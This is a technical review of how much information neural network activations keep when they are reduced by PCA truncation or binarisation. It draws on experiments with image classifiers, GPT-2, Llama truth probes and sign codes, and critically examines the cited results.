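PCA orders the components by λⱼ, regardless of gⱼ. With a linear readout, the effects of removing several components also add up because their coordinates are uncorrelated, so thousands of components with tiny variances can have a large effect together even if no single one does.

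Applied to a margin instead of a single logit, the rule says more about which answers will change. In the small classifier from the start, the margin of cat over dog has these slopes along the four components:

| Component | Variance | Slope of the margin | Mean square change if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −2.5 | 3.125 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.0375 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.1125 |

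Removing the fourth component does as much damage as removing the second and third together, although those two have nine times its variance. The cat photograph has coordinates of 0.3 and 0.1 along the last two components, so truncation lowers cat's margin by 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.3, half from each component, and turns a lead of 0.1 into a deficit of 0.2. On average, the best two components to keep for this margin would be the first and the fourth. But this photograph has an unusually large coordinate along the second component, and losing it would leave cat 0.5 behind.

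Training can push the two factors in opposite directions. In the two-dimensional example, if the margin's slope along the nuisance direction were a tenth of its slope along the class direction, the nuisance component would add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to a signal of ±1, and about 16% of the answers would be wrong. Training that reduces errors will therefore flatten the slope along the nuisance direction, so the component with the most variance ends up with almost no effect on the answer. In a network close to neural collapse, little nuisance variation remains, which is why truncation worked so well there.

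### An easy feature and a hard one

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) studies a case where what the network computes is known in advance. A small fully connected network was trained to report two features of a 32-bit string. The easy feature is the value of one bit. The hard feature is the parity of four others, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. Flipping any of the four bits flips the parity, so knowing only three of them doesn't help. The remaining bits are noise. The trained network got both features right on every test input, and both answers come from a linear readout of the same last hidden layer.

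Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature nevertheless accounts for over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard feature for around 5%. A plot of the top two components shows two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy bit, with no visible sign of parity.

In the 2024 paper's truncation test, the network identified the easy feature perfectly with two components kept, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. Lampinen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, dropping the top components and keeping the rest. Accuracy then fell on the easy feature before it fell on the hard one. The reversed test takes almost no extra work and is a good check on any claim that the top components contain what matters.

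Both features need logits of about the same strength. If each feature had its own direction and the hard one had a tenth of the variance, the rule implies that the slope along the hard feature's direction would have to be about √10 (roughly three) times the slope along the easy one's. Lampinen and colleagues found evidence consistent with this. They shifted the layer's activations along the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent. Flipping the hard feature's labels took a much smaller shift than flipping the easy feature's. Each shift changed only its own feature's labels, except for extremely large shifts along the hard feature's direction.

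The number of components needed also depends on what else the network has to compute. With one easy feature, parity separated along the third component. Each easy feature the experimenters added pushed parity one component further down, to the sixth with four easy features. A network with hundreds of easy features might represent a hard one in a very late component. If truncation removed that component, the network could still match the original on ordinary inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones.

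The order of learning partly explains why the easy feature has more variance than parity. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately (a linear readout can recover it from the untrained network with at least 98% accuracy), and the feature's variance keeps growing long after that, especially while the network is learning parity. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on parity first and added the easy feature later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance.

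The rest of the gap seems to arise because a hard feature can be represented in many ways. A network can compute parity from different intermediate results, which add variance that depends on the four bits but doesn't track parity itself. To include this variance, the experimenters measured how much all the patterns of the four bits explained together. With simultaneous training, the gap remained large even on this measure. With parity trained first, the gap vanished, and in some cases there was a slight bias towards the hard feature. So the 5% understates how much of the layer's variance comes from computing parity, though a truncation test would still discard most of that variance.

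The variance a feature takes up depends on how common it is as well as how difficult it is. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, although the network got both right. There are also exceptions to the bias towards easy features. When dropout, which switches off random units during training, was combined with some common optimisers, the hard feature took up slightly more variance than the easy one. In residual convolutional networks, an object's shape took up more variance than its colour, even though the networks learned colour first, but colour took up more when the images contained other objects as distractors. A component's variance is therefore a poor guide to a feature's difficulty as well as to its importance.

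In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues argue that the features with large variance are real and do affect the answers, so finding them is progress. But it is hard to get a complete account by looking at the activations. Causal experiments help less than one might hope, because researchers usually choose which directions to manipulate by first running PCA or regression, so they don't test features those methods missed.

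Giving every dimension equal weight, regardless of variance, would not fix the problem either. The network has two outputs, so at most two of the last hidden layer's dimensions can affect them, by the same algebra that gave nine for ten classes. The rest don't affect its behaviour, so this method would mostly measure noise. Lampinen and colleagues instead recommend describing the system's behaviour as fully as possible, then checking which parts of it the known features fail to explain. This would work immediately in the parity network, because an experimenter who kept two components would see that one of the two answers had become random. It is much harder when nobody has a full list of what the network does.

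### Truncating GPT-2

A language model is also a classifier. At each position in a text, it computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary by multiplying the last residual-stream vector by an *unembedding matrix*. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, far more than the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so the algebra that restricted ten classes to nine dimensions gives no useful limit here.

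In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) used a projection to truncate the 768-dimensional residual stream in blocks 3 to 8 of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 12 blocks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so guessing evenly among 47 tokens would give a perplexity of 47.

| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
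|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

An image classifier lost 0.02 percentage points of accuracy when Yadav kept 95% of the variance. GPT-2 is close to useless when the same share is kept, and removing even 0.1% of the variance triples its perplexity.

Salfati works for fraQtl, a compression company, and a companion study by the same author recommends rounding over discarding dimensions, so the company has an interest in the result. The perplexities come from only 16 samples of text. The small sample can't explain a jump from 47 to 3,441, but it would matter for smaller differences. The table also has no row for random directions.

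Damage in one block also reaches the next, so these figures are weak evidence of what truncating a single layer would do. In a different experiment, on the larger model Mistral 7B, Salfati found that replacing the last block with a linear approximation raised perplexity by 1.71, whereas replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151. Each replacement changed the inputs to the following blocks, so the approximations, which were fitted to the original inputs, became less accurate.

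Salfati explains the GPT-2 result with a version of the rule above, in which importance is variance times sensitivity. Salfati added noise along each component in turn, with a standard deviation of 1% of the activation vector's length, and found that sensitivity was about the same in all 768 directions. The paper concludes that importance is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard. But if sensitivity is the same everywhere, importance is proportional to variance and just as concentrated, so the components with the most variance are the ones to keep.

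Other measurements on GPT-2 make the explanation even less plausible. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pushed the residual stream before the seventh block and measured how much the model's predictions changed over about two million tokens. They compared pushes in completely random directions with pushes along the difference between two random vectors that had the same covariance as real activations. These differences lie mostly along the high-variance components, and pushes along them changed the predictions more than completely random pushes of the same length. On average, GPT-2 seems to be more sensitive in the directions in which its activations vary most, although the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

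So the slopes give no reason to expect PCA to do badly on GPT-2. A better explanation is probably that the percentages are misleading.

### One token can hold most of the variance

In many language models, the first token of a text has an enormous activation vector in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found it to be thousands of times its usual length in several models, and proved what this does to the variance. Put the vectors of all tokens in a text into the rows of a matrix X, with x₀ for the first token. The largest squared singular value σ₁² is the most squared length that any one direction can account for. It must be at least as large as what the direction of x₀ itself accounts for:

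σ₁² ≥ ‖x₀‖² + Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖² cos² θᵢ,

where the sum runs over the other tokens and θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀. If x₀ is long enough, the first term alone is nearly the whole total.

Suppose a text has 256 tokens, the length of Salfati's calibration samples, and the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. That vector's direction then accounts for at least 10,000 of the 10,255 units of squared length, or 97.5%. Subtracting the mean, as PCA does, hardly changes this. The other 255 tokens share the remaining 2.5%, so a truncation that discards 1% of the total could discard 40% of the variation among them.

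Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing one layer's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, which prevented the huge vector from forming. Their measure of how evenly the variance is spread, which is near zero when one direction dominates, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the huge activations to a single layer, and reports that from that layer on, the first token's vector is nearly the same for every input. A component that mainly describes this vector therefore carries almost no information about the text's content.

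GPT-2 wasn't among the six models in the main comparison by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, but there are good reasons to suspect the same thing there. Two of its 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after block 3, according to Salfati. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and three dimensions often dominate measures of similarity between activation vectors in models such as GPT-2 and BERT, and that these are not the dimensions that matter most to the model's behaviour. A clean test would fit the components without the first token, leave that token undamaged, and report explained variance for the remaining ones. (Huge activations cause a separate problem for rounding, because they stretch the grid.)

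In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) removed parts of the residual stream in LLaMa2 models and found that the first token's vector is essential. Attention heads have to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, even when none of them is relevant, and they put the excess on the first token. This effect, called an *attention sink*, depends on the first token's huge vector.

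Cancedda used the unembedding matrix, rather than variance, to order the directions from those that change the logits most per unit of movement to those that change them least. This ranks directions by slope alone, and it measures that slope only along the direct path to the logits, skipping the layers in between. It was as unreliable as ranking by variance. The last 5% of directions have almost no direct effect on the logits, yet removing them after an early layer of the 13-billion-parameter model raised its loss considerably.

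Two further experiments traced the importance of the last 5% to the first token. When Cancedda exchanged the filtered part of the residual stream between different texts at the same position, which leaves the first token unchanged because it is the same in every text, the last 5% no longer made a special difference. Filtering only the first token brought the effect back. With the last 5% kept, removing a quarter of the model's directions after layer 12 raised the average loss per token only from 2.47 to 2.74 (a perplexity of about 15.5 instead of 11.8). The slope in the rule therefore has to include everything the later layers do with a direction.

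Cancedda's result is also a reason to doubt that the GPT-2 figures hold generally. A language model can lose many directions at one layer and still work reasonably well if the experimenter chooses them with some care. Its performance still drops more than the image classifiers' did, and none of the language-model experiments here found that anything close to nine dimensions out of 512 was enough.

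### What the small components contain

Language models seem to encode word order, among other things, in directions with little variance. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports experiments on models that produce text by gradually removing noise from a set of vectors. In these experiments, projecting the vectors onto their top components could preserve much of the variance while making the vectors less sensitive to word order.

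With 32 components kept at every step of generation, about 93% of the word pairs in the text were repeats. Its perplexity, measured with GPT-2 Large, was still only 7.53, which would normally be a sign of fluent writing, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Salfati's perplexities don't have this weakness, because they measure how well the damaged model predicts text that people wrote. Anyone who judges a truncated model by the text it generates also needs to check for repetition.

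*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) measures the angle between the main directions of variance and the direction that raises the logit of the token the model is about to predict. Averaged over the layers of ten language models, the angle was about 84° to 87°, depending on the set of prompts. Guda takes this as a sign that most of the variation in a model's activations is kept separate from the prediction. The angle alone is weak evidence for that, since in 4,096 dimensions a random direction is typically about 87° away from a ten-dimensional subspace. It does show that the main directions of variance are of little use for identifying the next token.

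Guda also disturbed different parts of the residual stream at an early layer. The high-variance part had a handful of directions, and the low-variance remainder had thousands. Scrambling the remainder changed the model's predictions 50 to 1,000 times as much as disturbing the high-variance part did, although each high-variance direction had a larger effect than a typical direction in the remainder. Many small terms λⱼgⱼ² adding up to a large total would produce this pattern. But part of the effect may simply come from shifting the mean activation. Guda's procedure doesn't assign the average activation vector to the high-variance part, so much of it probably ends up in the remainder. Scrambling the remainder would then also move the activations away from the mean around which the later weights were trained.

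### How much variance does truth take up?

For some properties there are direct measurements of how much variance their directions hold. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones, using the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token. The probe's weight vector is the *truth direction*. At layer 25, its share of the variance depended heavily on the kind of statement:

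| Kind of statement | Truth direction | Largest direction at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 17.01% | 29.25% |
| The same, with "not" | 13.62% | 8.51% |
| Two such facts joined by "and" | 29.30% | 18.46% |
| How many of two cities are in a country | 3.28% | 11.63% |
| How many of five cities are in a country | 1.12% | 42.63% |
| Counts for two countries, six cities | 1.06% | 34.75% |
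| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.01% | 32.56% |
| Arithmetic with two operations | 0.67% | 35.95% |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.49% | 28.17% |

Arithmetic with one operation is close to the two-dimensional example. True and false equations separate along the truth direction, even though it holds only 1% of the variance and another direction holds 33%. Without further training, the same probe also worked on the three simplest kinds of statement about cities, where it scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one 96% of the time.

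A direction that holds about 1% of the variance can also separate true from false statements much less well. For counts over five cities, where the truth direction holds slightly more variance than in one-step arithmetic, even a probe trained on those statements ranked only 82% of such pairs correctly. With two or three arithmetic operations, true and false equations were mostly intermixed. The share was small in the two-dimensional example because the nuisance was large. In these harder tasks it is small partly because true and false statements barely differ along the direction, and we can't tell the two cases apart from the percentage alone.

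None of these shares is tiny for a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction picked at random would hold about 0.02% of the variance on average, and even the 0.49% for three-step arithmetic is about twenty times that. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the model's own answers, so their figures give the variance in the rule but not the slope, and they don't show whether the model uses these directions.

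## How much accuracy survives when each activation is reduced to on or off?

Binarisation keeps every unit but records only whether it is on (above zero) or off, whereas PCA truncation keeps exact values along a few directions. Binarising the last layers of an image classifier lowers accuracy very little. The loss is larger in some earlier layers, and in tasks that need finer distinctions than the name of a class.

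### Ones and zeros in an ImageNet network

Agrawal and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet, with five convolutional layers (conv-1 to conv-5) followed by two fully connected layers (fc-6 and fc-7). They ran it on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset with 20 kinds of object and about 5,000 images each for training and testing. For each layer, they trained one linear classifier on the intact activations and another on the activations reduced to ones and zeros.

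A photograph can show several kinds of object at once, so the measure here is *mean average precision* (mAP) instead of accuracy. For each class, the classifier ranks all the test images, and the average precision approaches 100% as the images that show the class move to the top. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions over all classes.

| Layer | Activations above zero | mAP, intact | mAP, on or off |
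|---|---|---|---|
| conv-1 | 87.5% | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| conv-2 | 44.5% | 45.3 | 43.0 |
| conv-3 | 31.8% | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| conv-4 | 32.0% | 54.5 | 51.5 |
| conv-5 | 27.7% | 65.6 | 60.8 |
| fc-6 | 16.1% | 71.7 | 71.5 |
| fc-7 | 21.6% | 74.1 | 73.7 |

In the two fully connected layers, the losses are no larger than the variation between runs. Conv-1 loses almost a third of its score. One reason is that nearly all its units are on. If the share of activations above zero is p, the on-off pattern holds at most

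H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per unit on average, which is 0.54 bits for conv-1. But this can't be the whole explanation. The limit is 0.85 bits in conv-5 and only 0.64 in fc-6, yet conv-5 loses 4.8 points and fc-6 loses 0.2. The magnitudes in conv-5 must therefore tell a linear classifier something that those in fc-6 don't.

The result for fc-7 shows that the on-off pattern is enough for a linear readout, but the magnitudes may also be informative. With ReLU, there is no simple way to test the magnitudes without the on-off pattern, because a unit is off exactly when its magnitude is zero.

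Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, reported a similar result for a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They binarised its last hidden layer, where on average 292 of the 512 units were on. Accuracy fell from 98.70% to 97.67% when they compared the binary codes with a statistical model, and to 96.45% when they counted the units in which two codes differed (the *Hamming distance*). On 6,000 test pairs, the smaller drop means about 140 mistakes instead of 78, though they describe the loss as slight.

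### Removing position instead of magnitude

Conv-5 applies 256 filters at each position of a 6 × 6 grid, producing 9,216 activations. Agrawal and colleagues tested how much the positions matter in two ways. In one test, they shuffled the grid positions differently for each image, keeping the outputs of all filters at a position together. In the other, they kept only each filter's largest output across the grid, leaving 256 numbers.

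| Layer | mAP, intact | mAP, positions shuffled | mAP, maximum only |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv-1 | 25.1 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
| conv-2 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 40.1 |
| conv-3 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 54.1 |
| conv-4 | 54.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 |
| conv-5 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 62.5 |

Shuffling lowered the score by 40% for conv-1 and by only 9% for conv-5. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, keeping only the maxima lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 41.5%, so the small loss in conv-5 isn't due to the small number of classes.

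Keeping only each filter's maximum gave better results than shuffling in every layer, although it discards more information. Shuffling doesn't change a filter's largest output, so you can compute the maxima from the shuffled grid, but not the reverse. A linear classifier can't compute them, because taking a maximum is not a linear operation. The scores therefore depend on the form of the information as well as the amount. This may also be why the maxima beat the intact activations in conv-3 and conv-4. The maxima change little when the object's position changes, and the classifier has far fewer weights to fit from 5,000 images.

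The results change when the task is detection, which requires drawing a box around each object as well as naming it. The detector classifies many candidate regions of the image, and a detection counts only if its box overlaps the object well enough. Binarising the conv-5 activations lowered the mAP from 47.6 to 45.7, but keeping only the maxima lowered it to 25.4. A region with a dog in one corner can produce nearly the same maxima as a region that fits the dog tightly, so the classifier can't distinguish the better box. Binarising preserves where on the grid each filter responded.

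A later experiment supports this explanation. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, trained a detector with the positions shuffled in the last layer before its detection stage. Its mAP was 34%, compared with 50% without shuffling. Shuffling barely changed the share of predictions with the right class, from 73.3% to 73.7%, but it doubled the share with the right class and a badly placed box, from 14.2% to 28.4%.

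Pooling over the grid doesn't remove all information about position, however. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small photographs in different cells of a black canvas and averaged each filter's output over the whole grid. A ResNet-18 trained to name the photograph's cell was right every time, even with 49 cells, so some filters must respond differently in different places. They also recovered the position from a frozen ImageNet classifier by training only a new linear readout. The small loss in conv-5 shows that classification hardly needs the grid, but the classifier may still use some information about position.

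### Replacing one layer inside a working network

A trained network may use information that its task doesn't require. When Fan and colleagues shuffled positions in the last 30% of the convolutional layers of a VGG-16 already trained on CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell from 74.10% to 23.49%. A new network trained with the shuffling in place reached 74.07%. Testing only the new network would not have shown that the original one relied on position in those layers.

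The corresponding test for magnitudes is to binarise one layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *On-Off Pattern Encoding and Path-Count Encoding as Deep Neural Network Representations*, describe such a test, which they ran in 2020. They replaced each activation aᵢ with its on-off value oᵢ (1 or 0), multiplied by a constant that keeps the layer's mean the same:

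õᵢ = oᵢ · (Σⱼ aⱼ) / (Σⱼ oⱼ).

Every unit that is on thus receives the average value of the units that are on.

They tested two small networks with five convolutional layers each, one trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Neither has biases, so the constant doesn't affect their classifications. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so multiplying one layer's activations by c multiplies all the logits by c and doesn't change which is highest. The constant does affect the classifications of the third network, a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

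On MNIST, accuracy stayed above 90% when either the first or the last convolutional layer's activations were replaced with on/off values, and fell further when a middle layer's were. Accuracy may hold up in the first layer because the digits are nearly black and white, so recording only where a filter responds loses little information. On CIFAR-10, replacing the last layer's activations left accuracy close to the original, and replacing a middle layer's again lowered it more. In both networks, accuracy tended to be lower where a larger share of the units was on, as in conv-1 above. In VGG-16, accuracy fluctuated from layer to layer but was high again near the end.

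These accuracies are lower bounds on how well the class can be read from the on-off pattern. If g stands for any rule that turns a pattern o into a label, and y for the correct label, then

max over g of P(g(o) = y) ≥ P(the network's later layers answer y).

The drop in accuracy at the middle layers doesn't prove that the on/off pattern there lacks the information needed to classify the input. The later layers are only one possible rule for classifying from that pattern, and training fitted them to the original magnitudes. High accuracy is easier to interpret, because it shows that the pattern contains enough information and that the existing weights can use it.

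Jung and colleagues also found that the on-off pattern of the last convolutional layer shows where an object is. They joined four ImageNet photographs into a mosaic and used a standard heat-map method to locate the one that belonged to a given class. In VGG-16, this method located the right photograph 97.0% of the time with the original activations and 97.4% with the on-off pattern. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet also did slightly better with the on-off pattern. But when they tested the maps by covering the pixels marked as most or least important, the original activations gave better results.

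### On-off patterns as hash codes

He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, recorded the on-off state of every ReLU unit in the network and treated the result as a hash code, a string of bits used to look up similar items. The pattern has a precise meaning in a ReLU network. With one hidden layer, the logits are

f(x) = W⁽²⁾ D(x) (W⁽¹⁾x + b⁽¹⁾) + b⁽²⁾,

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. All inputs with the same pattern have the same D, so the network applies the same linear formula to them. Their logits can still differ, because x itself differs.

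The *redundancy ratio*, (n − m)/n, measures how often images share a pattern, where n is the number of images and m is the number of different patterns. In well-trained networks of sufficient size it was close to zero, so almost every image had its own pattern. The ratio was also almost zero for an untrained network on MNIST, so a low ratio isn't evidence that the patterns contain useful information about the class. If every training image has its own pattern, a lookup table can classify all of them correctly, whatever the patterns mean. The useful test is whether a simple classifier can label new images from their patterns.

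On MNIST, the classifier labelled each image by its nearest neighbours among the training codes and was right for 98.6% to 99.5% of images across five convolutional networks. A stricter test sorted the codes into ten clusters without using labels, then matched the clusters to the digits. Accuracy was at least 98.3% for four of the networks but only 69.9% for the fifth, DenseNet-28. Codes of the same digit were close together in that network too, but they apparently didn't form one compact group per digit.

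He and colleagues found that three conditions mattered most:

- **Width.** With three hidden units there are only 2³ = 8 possible codes for 60,000 training images, and accuracy on MNIST was about 25%. With up to 100 units it rose above 90%.
- **Training time.** Accuracy from the codes increased as training went on, even in networks whose codes were nearly all different from the start.
- **Number of training images.** On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from about 10%, which is chance, to 45% as the training set grew from 10 images to 40,000.

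Weight decay, batch normalisation and limits on the size of training updates had smaller effects. Giving 10% to 30% of the training images random labels made the codes somewhat worse.

They also classified from one layer's code at a time in a fully connected network with five hidden layers. Accuracy rose steadily with depth, whereas Jung and colleagues found a dip in the middle layers. The last layer's code did about as well as the code for the whole network. The two tests used different networks and different readouts. A simple classifier does badly on first-layer codes, but in Jung and colleagues' test all the network's remaining layers help to decode them.

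| Network and data | Layer | Readout | Intact | On or off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network, PASCAL photographs | conv-1 | new, linear | 25.1 mAP | 17.7 mAP |
| ImageNet network, PASCAL photographs | fc-7 | new, linear | 74.1 mAP | 73.7 mAP |
| Face network, pairs of photographs | last hidden | new, statistical model | 98.70% | 97.67% |
| Five convolutional layers, MNIST | first or last | original | – | over 90% |
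| Five hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | all | new, linear | about 50% | about 50% |

Jung and colleagues plot most of their accuracies as curves, so the MNIST row has no exact figure for the intact network. In the last row, the figure for the intact network is the network's own accuracy, and a linear classifier trained on the intact activations might be more accurate.

All these networks use ReLU, so "off" means exactly zero. Göring and colleagues extended the nearest-neighbour test to smoother activation functions and replaced the magnitudes in every layer at once. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a network to give different images codes that are as far apart as possible.

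### When the order of near neighbours matters

Engineers now binarise embeddings, the vectors that language models produce to represent whole texts, because reducing each number to one bit cuts storage to 1/32. Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, compared classification with retrieval (finding the documents that answer a query). For one model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, binarising the embeddings caused only a small loss in performance on both tasks.

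Also cutting the number of dimensions hurt retrieval far more than classification. An embedding from another model, gte-Qwen2, has 3,584 numbers of 32 bits each. With only 0.01% of that storage, or about 11 bits per text, classification with a newly trained linear classifier kept 99.5% of its original score, while retrieval kept 5.9%. Four of the five classification tasks have only two labels, such as toxic or not toxic, so a single well-chosen bit could encode the label. For retrieval, 11 bits allow only 2,048 different codes, so some documents in a larger collection must share a code, and a search can't tell them apart.

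Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, report worse results for one-bit embeddings. Across 38 tasks and four models, one-bit codes did significantly worse than the original embeddings in every category of task, including classification, whereas 8-bit codes lost at most 1.5 percentage points overall. Width may explain part of the disagreement, as it did for the hash codes, because many of the embeddings they tested had far fewer dimensions than gte-Qwen2's.

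Results also conflict for sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a language model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on binarised features beat those trained on the model's own activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that binarising the features made classifiers worse.

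Retrieval suffers most because it depends on small differences in distance. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) measures how often quantizing vectors changes which of two is closer to a third. One-bit codes reversed 35.9% of these comparisons. Among the fifth of comparisons where the two distances were most similar, they reversed 47.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Four-bit codes reversed 2.1% of all comparisons and 10.1% of the closest ones. Two of the four datasets contain hand-designed image descriptors rather than network activations, so these percentages may not apply to embeddings.

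## Does the network compute with signs or only contain them?

A classifier trained on on-off patterns can show that the patterns contain information about the class, but the network may be using something else. Göring and colleagues damaged the signs and the magnitudes separately inside working image classifiers. Accuracy collapsed when they flipped a fifth of the signs, but often survived when they replaced every magnitude with noise. They conclude that wide, deep networks classify mainly through a binary code. Most of their results also fit the less surprising explanation that a network needs the approximate direction of each activation vector, which is mostly determined by the signs.

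### Reading the class from the last layer's signs

Göring and colleagues call the list of signs Sⱼ the *sign code*. They study activation functions φ whose output has the same sign as their input, counting a ReLU output of zero as −1. These include ReLU, tanh, SiLU and GELU. The last two are smooth relatives of ReLU that pass large positive inputs almost unchanged, reduce large negative ones to almost zero, and dip slightly below zero in between. With any of these functions, a unit's sign shows which side of the hyperplane wⱼ · h + bⱼ = 0 the previous layer's vector h is on.

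They trained 540 networks, using three architectures (plain fully connected networks, ResNet-18s and vision transformers), all four activation functions, three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), five training set sizes and three random starts. They then classified each test image using the labels of the 15 training images whose last-layer sign codes were nearest to its own. The accuracy was close to the network's own for every architecture, activation function and dataset.

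These were all large networks. To see how much size matters, they trained another 353 on CIFAR-10 with SiLU, varying width and depth. They measured the *sign gap*, the absolute difference between the network's error rate and the nearest-neighbour classifier's. It was large in narrow or shallow networks and fell below 0.03 once both width and depth were large enough. They describe the fall as steady, but in a smaller check on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, widening an eight-layer network increased the gap. With 256 units per layer, the network classified 81.7% of images correctly, and the classifier using the 20 nearest sign codes got 80.9% right. With 1,024 units per layer, the figures were 82.6% and 77.8%. Adding two layers to the wider network reduced the gap to half a percentage point.

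Neural collapse can't explain the result, because in the plain networks checked, activations still varied more within classes than between them. But width should help for a geometric reason. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors at an angle θ with probability θ/π, so the share of signs that differ estimates the angle between the vectors entering the layer, and more units make the estimate more precise. For an angle of 60°, a third of the signs differ on average, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points for 64 units and 1.5 for 1,024. Trained hyperplanes aren't random, but the signs in a wide enough layer will tend to preserve nearest neighbours even if later layers don't use signs in any special way. A fair test therefore compares the sign codes with a nearest-neighbour classifier on the intact activations, as well as with the network itself.

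### Flipping signs and randomising magnitudes

To test what the networks use, Göring and colleagues kept the original readout and corrupted the activations in every hidden layer. In their first intervention, they flipped the sign of each unit's activation with probability α and left its magnitude unchanged. The next layer computed its activations from the corrupted vector, and they then flipped signs in that layer the same way.

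The second intervention takes two runs:

1. Run the intact network on the image and store the sign of every unit in every layer.
2. Run it again, and in each layer replace the magnitudes of randomly picked units with |η|, where η is a new draw from a standard normal distribution.
3. Before passing a layer's vector on, give every unit its stored sign, whatever sign the damaged input would have produced.

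At α = 1, every magnitude in the network is noise and every sign is correct.

| Network | Data | 20% of signs flipped | All magnitudes random, clean signs enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, all four functions | CIFAR-10 | near chance | 93–95% accuracy |
| Plain, tanh | SVHN | near chance | loses about 2 points |
| Plain, SiLU | SVHN | near chance | loses about 32 points |
| Plain, GELU | SVHN | near chance | loses about 34 points |
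| Plain, ReLU | SVHN | near chance | loses about 36 points |

The ResNets classified as well with random magnitudes as with their own. The plain tanh network's accuracy fell from 80% to 78%. Flipping 10% of its signs reduced its accuracy to chance.

Flipping the sign of a ReLU unit that is off changes nothing, because its activation is zero. Flipping one that is on produces a negative number, which no ReLU unit outputs, so the next layer receives inputs unlike any in training. Some of the damage from flipping therefore has little to do with the binary code. But these unfamiliar inputs can't be the main reason for the collapse, because the tanh networks collapsed too, and a flipped tanh activation stays within its normal range.

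Göring and colleagues explain the losses in the plain networks by the symmetry of φ. Any function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign with its input, and an even part, (φ(z) + φ(−z))/2. The even part is the same for z and −z, so the sign of z gives no information about it. At z = 1 the even part is 0.50 for ReLU, 0.34 for GELU, 0.23 for SiLU and 0 for tanh. The losses follow the same order, but the fit is loose, since SiLU's even part is less than half of ReLU's and its loss is only four points smaller.

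The noise itself may matter more, because the procedure, taken literally, sets inactive ReLU units to −|η| instead of 0, so units that should contribute nothing contribute as much as the others. In a tanh network, positive and negative activations normally have similar magnitudes, so the same replacement does less harm.

### Enforcing the clean signs

The two interventions damage different things, and in the second the experimenter also puts correct information about the image back in at every layer. The surviving accuracy therefore can't show that the network would recover by itself from damaged magnitudes.

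At α = 1, the last hidden layer of a plain network outputs its own clean signs multiplied by fresh noise, whatever the earlier layers computed. Replacing "every magnitude in every layer" therefore, in effect, damages only one layer. The same is true of a ResNet if the replacement covers the outputs of all residual blocks, because only the noise in the last block then reaches the readout. Before the readout, a ResNet averages each filter's output over the image grid. On a 4 × 4 grid, which is usual for CIFAR-10 images, this averages 16 random magnitudes and cuts the noise to a quarter. Göring and colleagues attribute the ResNets' immunity to the connections that carry each block's input past it, but averaging could account for some of it.

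They anticipate the objection to enforcing the signs. They describe the second intervention as a causal-mediation test, which holds one intermediate quantity fixed and measures what remains of the computation. It isn't meant to test whether the network could restore the signs. If the random magnitudes could affect later layers, they would cause sign errors there, and the experiment would no longer isolate magnitudes.

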